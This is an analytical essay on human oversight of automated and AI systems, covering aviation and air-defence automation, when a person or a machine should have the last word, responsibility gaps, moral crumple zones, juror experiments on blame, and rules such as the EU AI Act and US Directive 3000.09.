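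A review of 18 aviation incidents and accidents by Rayo and colleagues, summarised by Woods, found that automation could counteract or overrule a crew's attempts to recover. One automated system could also compensate for another's fault until the aircraft reached an unusual state that was even harder for the crew to handle. The transfer of control to the pilots could be late and abrupt. These cases show how automation can make an emergency worse, but not how often it does so, because the sample would not include flights on which automation prevented an accident.

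### Does more automation make recovery harder?

*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) starts from a 2014 meta-analysis in which Linda Onnasch and colleagues examined 18 experiments. For each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation and correlated the ranking with how well people performed. A correlation of 1 would mean that performance always rose with automation, and −1 that it always fell.

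The average correlation between the amount of automation and performance was 0.51 for routine work and −0.34 when the automation failed and people had to take over. More automation therefore tended to help while it worked and to make recovery harder when it failed.

The trade-off looked sharpest when automation went from analysing information to selecting actions. In the six experiments that covered this change, the correlations were 0.68 and −0.90. But the second figure comes from only two experiments, because the other four did not measure how people performed after taking over. It is weak support for a general rule that machines should analyse information and people should select the actions.

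Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces at all. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so their behaviour is essentially unpredictable. This is a good reason not to apply the correlations directly to an airliner, but it does not cast doubt on the trade-off within the experiments themselves.

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), an experiment closer to military work, found that people responded faster in a monitoring task when the computer located and identified targets but the pilot controlled weapon release than when everything was automated. This suggests that leaving the last step to a person can keep them engaged, but faster responses don't necessarily mean better decisions about whether to fire.

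Adaptive automation tries to avoid the trade-off by shifting work between the person and the machine as conditions change. The F-16 system is an extreme case, since it takes over only in an emergency. Johnson's meta-analysis combines 35 studies and reports these average benefits, in the same units as the meta-analyses of people working with AI:

| Outcome | Benefit of adaptive automation | 95% interval |
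|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Reduction in workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

These figures are less reliable than they look. Johnson gives them as approximate, does not list the 35 studies, and reports no measure of how much their results varied. Her reference list omits two of the studies she cites on workload. She also combines comparisons of adaptive automation against fixed automation with comparisons against manual work. An advantage over manual work may come from the automation itself rather than from its ability to adapt.

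Johnson sensibly recommends that people be able to override the machine quickly, but she does not separately estimate the effect of this. Her point about what triggers a change has more specific support. In experiments by Jürgen Sauer and colleagues, people sometimes felt more tired and anxious when automation took over because their performance had dropped than when an event triggered it or they controlled the change themselves. None of the 35 studies measured whether people kept their skills in the long term, so they cannot show whether someone could still take over after years of use.

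Findings on partly automated driving are also mixed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some earlier studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road and others did not.

### Alternatives to watching the machine

Paul Scharre, a military technology researcher, told Breaking Defense that it was unreasonable to expect someone to do nothing 99 per cent of the time "and then leap in". *Augmented cognition requires a psychologically sound human role* says that the better an AI performs, the harder its mistakes are to recognise, and proposes a method for giving people an active part in the work instead.

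**Judging first.** People can make their own decision before they see the machine's. This keeps them involved in every case and reveals disagreements they might otherwise miss. However, it takes time, and the review of 52 clinical studies suggests it may reduce the AI's benefit. It could suit a hospital reviewing scans or a command checking a fixed target, but not a crew with 36 seconds to avoid a collision.

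**Machines that criticise.** The person can instead make the plan while the machine looks for problems in it. The tool at Penda's clinics works this way, and clinicians with access to it made fewer errors. The Zurich control centre also had software that warned controllers when two aircraft were getting too close. According to the BFU, its visual alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, in time for the controller to separate the aircraft without TCAS.

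But technicians were working on the radar system that night, and the visual alert was unavailable. The controller did not know this, and his screen did not show it. An audible alert sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it. A controller in Karlsruhe also received a warning and tried to phone Zurich, but could not get through. The investigators recommended that controllers' workstations show when the alert is unavailable, and that the sound continue until someone acknowledges it. Without a notice that the alert is unavailable, a controller cannot tell whether the warning system has stopped working or has found no problem.

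When two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Detecting the disagreement would have been enough for MCAS, because the software could have done nothing. A system that has to keep working needs a third sensor, so that it can rely on the two that agree.

Extra sensors help much less if they can fail together. Suppose each of two sensors fails on one flight in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on one flight in 100 million. But if ice blocks both on one flight in a million, this shared cause produces about 100 double failures for every one that happens by chance. Scharre was discussing the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which began when ice blocked all the aircraft's speed probes at about the same time. The autopilot then disconnected, and the crew had to take over.

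A second sensor of a different type is less likely to share the first one's fault. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported approaching American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. *Human Says No* explains that the satellite had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as a launch. Ground radar, which was not vulnerable to the same error, detected no missiles. Petrov's decision strongly supports letting people overrule a warning, but one success does not show how often such decisions are right.

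### When should the machine prevail?

The last word matters only when the person and the machine disagree, so their overall accuracy is not enough to settle who should have it. Let *q* be the probability that the machine is right when they disagree, *M* the harm if the machine prevails and is wrong, and *P* the harm if the person prevails and is wrong. Giving the machine the last word does less harm on average when *q* > *M*/(*M* + *P*), by the same reasoning as for recalls in breast screening.

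Suppose the software in the air-defence unit classifies 99 per cent of objects correctly and the commander 95 per cent, with independent errors, and that half of the objects are hostile. When the software labels an object hostile and the commander disagrees, the software is right 84 per cent of the time:

0.99 × 0.05 / (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) = 0.84

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold for firing is 50 per cent and the software should prevail. If destroying an airliner is ten times as bad as letting a missile through, the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 91 per cent, and the commander should prevail.

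Now suppose the commander thinks the object is hostile and the software labels it friendly. The software is again right 84 per cent of the time, but a mistake by it would now do less harm, so the threshold is only 1/11, or 9 per cent, and the software should prevail. With these figures, either should be able to prevent a launch, and neither should be able to order one alone. Who should have the last word can therefore depend on the action.

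The answer also depends on how common threats are. If only one object in ten is hostile, the software is right in 37 per cent of the cases where it alone detects a threat. The commander should then prevail even if both mistakes are equally bad. A rule that works during an attack can therefore be wrong once airliners return and threats become rarer.

In an F-16, a needless automatic pull-up usually wastes a few seconds, while a missed one can kill the pilot. If a missed pull-up is 1,000 times as bad as a needless one, the machine should override the pilot whenever it has more than about a 0.1 per cent chance of being right. The designers still made it wait until well past that point, partly because a pilot who switches it off after too many needless pull-ups loses its protection.

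This calculation assumes that the person can make a judgement in time, which may not be true. A veto works only if there is enough time to notice the problem, understand it and act. When there isn't, the choice is between letting the machine act and having nothing happen. The F-16 pilot is better off if the machine acts, while the air-defence unit in the example would usually do better to hold fire.

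### Designing the veto

Keeping a person in the loop, which the National Academies call "management by consent", means the machine acts only if the person approves. This suits actions that are hard to undo, provided there is time to judge them. With a person on the loop, the machine acts unless the person objects, which is reasonable only when the action is less dangerous than delay.

An override also has to last. The Lion Air captain could counter MCAS only until it started again. If a pilot repeatedly resists the software, it should at least stop and report the disagreement, unless it has strong evidence that the pilot is wrong or incapacitated. Stopping the machine also shouldn't take away what the person needs to continue, as it did when the Ethiopian crew cut the power and lost the electric switches.

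A veto can also be narrower than full control. In 2004 the Überlingen investigators recommended that pilots be allowed to refuse a TCAS instruction if following it would endanger the aircraft, but never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. A crew told to climb could then stay level if it had to, but could not descend into the path of an aircraft whose crew was obeying TCAS.

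## Who is responsible for what a human–machine team does?

"Responsible" has several meanings, and who made the final decision matters more for some of them than for others. When something goes wrong, people tend to look first at that person, such as the pilot who could have cut the power or the commander who could have held fire.

### Cause, blame, liability and explanation

Suppose the software in the air-defence unit labels an airliner hostile, the operator passes the label on and the commander fires. All three have helped to *cause* the passengers' deaths, and the formulas for the human share of a decision try to measure this kind of contribution.

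A person is *blameworthy* only if they also knew better, or could have, and had a real alternative. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay compensation or accept punishment, and the law sometimes imposes it without blame. In many countries, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective product even if it took reasonable care. Someone may also *owe an explanation*. The passengers' families can reasonably demand one from headquarters even if an inquiry finds nobody at fault.

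Kropp and Renner also distinguish accountability, which looks back at what someone did, from responsibility, which looks forward to what someone ought to do. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) connects the two. Operators often have the job of catching errors before they cause harm. If that job is too demanding or conflicts with their other duties, blaming them for failing at it would be unfair.

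### Matthias's argument for a gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone seems answerable although no one meets the usual conditions for blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn create such gaps. His argument has six steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only if they had control. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among suitable alternatives.
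2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The manual tells operators how the machine will behave, so they are responsible for the results of normal use. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual says, the manufacturer is responsible.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules during use, so its manufacturer cannot predict what it will do in a particular case. If it uses a neural network, nobody can directly inspect what it has learned.
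4. Operators often cannot supervise such a machine, because it is too fast, has more information than they do, or replaces an expert who is unavailable.
5. For some harms, therefore, neither the manufacturer nor the operator has enough control to be responsible.
6. Society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually minimise waiting times, but could not have predicted this particular wait.

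The third step applies to fewer systems than it may seem. Many hospitals and armed forces use software that stays the same until someone updates it, so the manufacturer can test the exact version in use. No one may be able to explain why the software gave a particular answer, but then the gap comes from opacity rather than from learning during use.

Matthias also accepts that some harms are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute signal delay, and it falls into a hole, society bears the cost. To show that the lift is different, he needs a reason why somebody should answer for it. The most plausible reason is that somebody chose to install it, but this also suggests that whoever made that choice is responsible.

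### Commanders and deployers who take a known risk

Commanders can know that a system will sometimes make mistakes without knowing when. Suppose tests show that the unit's automatic mode would fire at one airliner in 10,000, and 200 airliners cross the area each day. A commander who leaves the mode on should expect it to fire at an airliner about every 50 days (10,000 / 200). We can blame the commander for this even though they cannot predict which airliner it will be, just as we blame drunk drivers who cannot predict whom they will hit.

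Matthias anticipates part of this reply. He concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings, but says that statistics about a machine's reliability don't help, because they don't rule out errors. But blame for taking a risk has never required certainty about the result. His objection works only if the commander had to control this particular launch to be responsible for it, rather than just the decision to use the automatic mode.

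The reply leaves some gaps in responsibility. If missiles are approaching and the airspace is closed, using the automatic mode may be a reasonable risk, and a commander whose unit hits a stray airliner may have done nothing wrong. The state could still owe the families compensation and an explanation. The commander also needs to have known about the error rate, so somebody must have measured it.

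### Organisations as responsible groups

Sometimes no individual knows enough to be blameworthy, but the organisation does. One department may know how often the software fails while another decides where to use it. List and Pettit argue that a group with its own views and goals can be an agent and can also be responsible. To be responsible, it must face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge the options and have control over what it does.

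A manufacturer or an army can meet these conditions. It can also do things that its employees cannot, such as compensate victims, withdraw a product or change its procedures. But a fine may fall on shareholders or taxpayers who had no part in the decision, and blaming the organisation can protect the managers who made that decision. Holding the organisation responsible should therefore not rule out holding its members responsible.

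Group responsibility is less useful when the work crosses organisational boundaries. A software company, an army and a government that share a database may not form a single group with views of its own, and each can say that checking the data was one of the others' job.

### Different gaps, different remedies

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that Matthias had described only one of four gaps. The last column of this table applies their distinctions to the air-defence unit:

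| Gap | What is missing | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone whom others can fairly blame | Testing the automatic mode and telling the commander its error rate |
| Moral accountability | People who understand their own part well enough to explain it to those affected | Labels that show their basis, and training in how the software fails |
| Public accountability | Institutions that can explain the decision to the public | Records of each decision, and investigators from outside the unit |
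| Active responsibility | People who know what they must do to prevent harm and are able to do it | A named officer who keeps the flight schedule current and has time to do so |

Closing one responsibility gap can leave another open. Families may receive compensation without an explanation, and a full explanation may show that nobody was to blame. After the strike on the school in Minab, the public knew that a commander had approved it but still had no official account of why the checks had failed.

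### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares some operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. As the nearest human, such an operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where part of the reactor core melted. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that supplied cooling water. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the reading they relied on wrongly suggested there was too much water. A valve that should have closed was stuck open. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident, but had chosen not to shut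 down the reactor. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had more information, but it was confusing. After ice blocked the speed probes and the autopilot disconnected, one pilot pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The controls did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing. At extreme angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the right response, but it set the warning off again. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Elish adds that US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, no matter how much of the flying the software does.

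Her third case is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. Uber's software had disabled the car's own emergency braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault.

WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that Vasquez received three years of supervised probation and that prosecutors did not charge Uber. The system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not identify her or predict her path. Federal investigators named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the main cause, and Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors. Vasquez's lawyer argued that an accident was inevitable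 once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee.

Vasquez is a less sympathetic example than the operators at Three Mile Island, because she could have seen Herzberg if she had been looking at the road. The authorities say she was watching a television show, while her lawyers say she was reading work messages. But she could deserve some blame and still be a crumple zone, if others with as much control over the risk received none. Uber had given her the job of watching a machine that rarely needs help, which people do badly.

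Operators are not always blamed when a machine fails. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had spent months on the case and found the manufacturer at fault. Elish concludes that "moral crumple zones", in which operators take the blame for failures they had little control over, are more likely to form right after a highly publicised accident. Her cases illustrate this well, but she chose them for that purpose, so they cannot show how common it is.

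*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) applies the idea to military teams. It warns that operators may be blamed for civilian deaths they could not have caused without the technology around them, and that this can cause moral injury.

### How people divide the blame

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, tested whether people assign more responsibility to a human whose teammate is an AI. In the first of four experiments, 302 participants imagined assessing bank loans with either a human colleague or an AI system. The team had discriminated against applicants, and the story did not show which partner had caused this. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated their own responsibility at 48 on average when their partner was an AI and 41 when it was human.

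In the other experiments, which also involved bank loans, the differences were 9 to 14 points. The effect appeared whether participants judged themselves or someone else. It seemed to arise because participants thought the AI had less freedom to act, rather than because they thought it lacked a mind.

If a machine cannot be responsible, people may be right to assign its human partner more responsibility than they would assign to one of two humans who could share it. But the partner may be no more at fault than if they had worked with another human, and the remaining responsibility could belong to the bank or the software's maker. The researchers did not preregister the experiments, and people might judge differently after a real accident with real evidence.

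A related experiment shows what can happen in court, where an AI system cannot be a defendant. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each, such as one about a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. About 36 per cent put some of it on the AI. The researchers then told everyone that the AI could not legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

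When jurors had blamed the AI, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim in 27 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on how the researchers counted it. Even a small shift can cost a victim a lot of money. Suppose a victim loses $100,000, and a juror who had assigned them no fault now assigns them 5 per cent. Where the law reduces compensation in proportion to fault, the victim receives $95,000. Under the stricter rule of contributory negligence, any fault can bar a claim, so the victim could receive nothing.

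Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims recover all the compensation they are due from any party that carelessly deployed or used the AI. This would help when one defendant cannot pay, but it would not restore money that victims lose because a jury has put some of the blame on them.

An experiment described by Medicine@Brown (2025) suggests that radiologists could fare worse with jurors for missing an abnormality that an AI correctly found than for missing it without any AI. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in cases against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. In a case where both the radiologist and the AI had missed a brain bleed, half of the participants sided with the patient. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), this fell to a third if they heard how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

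Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, note that lay jurors in US experiments were also more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting AI advice. They point out that this might not apply where court-appointed experts decide. If it does apply, a doctor who is fairly sure the AI is wrong still has a legal reason to follow it, which makes the right to overrule it less useful.

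### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions in 2018 for keeping people in control of autonomous systems, and so for preventing responsibility gaps:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** people can trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand what the system can do and accept that others may hold them to account for it.

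Neither condition requires someone to approve every action. The F-16 system that pulled an unconscious pilot out of a dive tracked his reasons well, because he wanted to stay alive. MCAS tracked the pilots' reasons badly even though they were awake, because it did not respond to their repeated attempts to raise the nose or to the fact that its sensor was wrong.

Soltanzadeh objects to both conditions. He thinks nobody can trace a jointly formed judgement, such as one formed by a radar and its operator, back to an individual. He also thinks "control" suggests influence in only one direction, whereas the software also shapes the beliefs and reasons of the person who is supposed to control it.

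The first objection is not decisive, because tracing requires finding at least one person who can answer for a decision, not its only cause. A surgeon who operates on the basis of a scan did not produce the diagnosis alone, but can still know how often such scans are misleading, decide whether to order another test, and explain that decision to the patient. Several people can be answerable for the same result in different ways.

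If nobody understands the system well enough to answer for it, the condition is not met. The condition is meant to identify systems that people should not use yet, so this result is not a flaw.

The second objection, that the software's influence threatens the commander's control, is harder to dismiss. It holds if the commander can't question the software and learn from experience when to trust it. Commanders have always relied on other people's reports, and nobody thinks this gives scouts control of the army, but a commander can question scouts and learn from experience which ones to trust.

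An organisation could satisfy the tracing requirement on paper by naming an operator as the answerable person, which would create a crumple zone. To prevent this, the organisation must give the operator enough time and information to judge well, and the authority to act on that judgement.

### What the rules give the overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act does not cover systems used only for military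 purposes.

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this judgement can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control of it. An automatic mode could therefore comply even if nobody approves each launch. Software that only recommends targets falls outside the directive.

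The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support only describes which software is not regulated as a medical device, rather than setting rules for oversight.

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty. The UN Secretary-General called for a binding treaty by 2026, but that year a group of government experts was still working on elements of a possible agreement. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Existing law, including the duty to verify targets, still applies to these weapons.

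| Rule | Time | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No minimum, though oversight must suit the risk and the context | Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias | Overseers must be able to override the output and stop the system |
| US Directive 3000.09 | No minimum for judging a target | Trained operators must be able to understand the interface | Commanders and operators exercise "appropriate" judgement, possibly long before the weapon fires |
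| FDA guidance | No duty on hospitals to allow time for a review | Exempt software must show the basis for its recommendations | The software may only support the professional, but the hospital decides how freely staff can disagree |
| Talks on autonomous weapons | No treaty requirement | No treaty requirement | No treaty requirement |

The rules do more to ensure that the people overseeing a machine have enough information than that they have enough time. This is partly because a regulator can inspect an interface before anyone uses it, whereas the time available depends on how many cases an employer or commander assigns and how quickly a threat develops. The US Army's Patriot crews had the authority to stop an engagement, but only about a minute to do so.

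People can also have less authority in practice than on paper. Clinicians at Penda's clinics could overrule a red warning, but doing so could lower their ranking among colleagues. Similarly, a doctor who is free to overrule an AI may hesitate if they expect jurors to side with it.

A hospital can measure how long its staff need to check each recommendation from a machine. If a careful check takes four minutes and a reader receives 30 recommendations an hour, the reader has only two minutes for each. The hospital would have to halve the number of recommendations or double the number of readers. If its managers know this and do neither, they deserve more of the blame for a missed error than the reader does.
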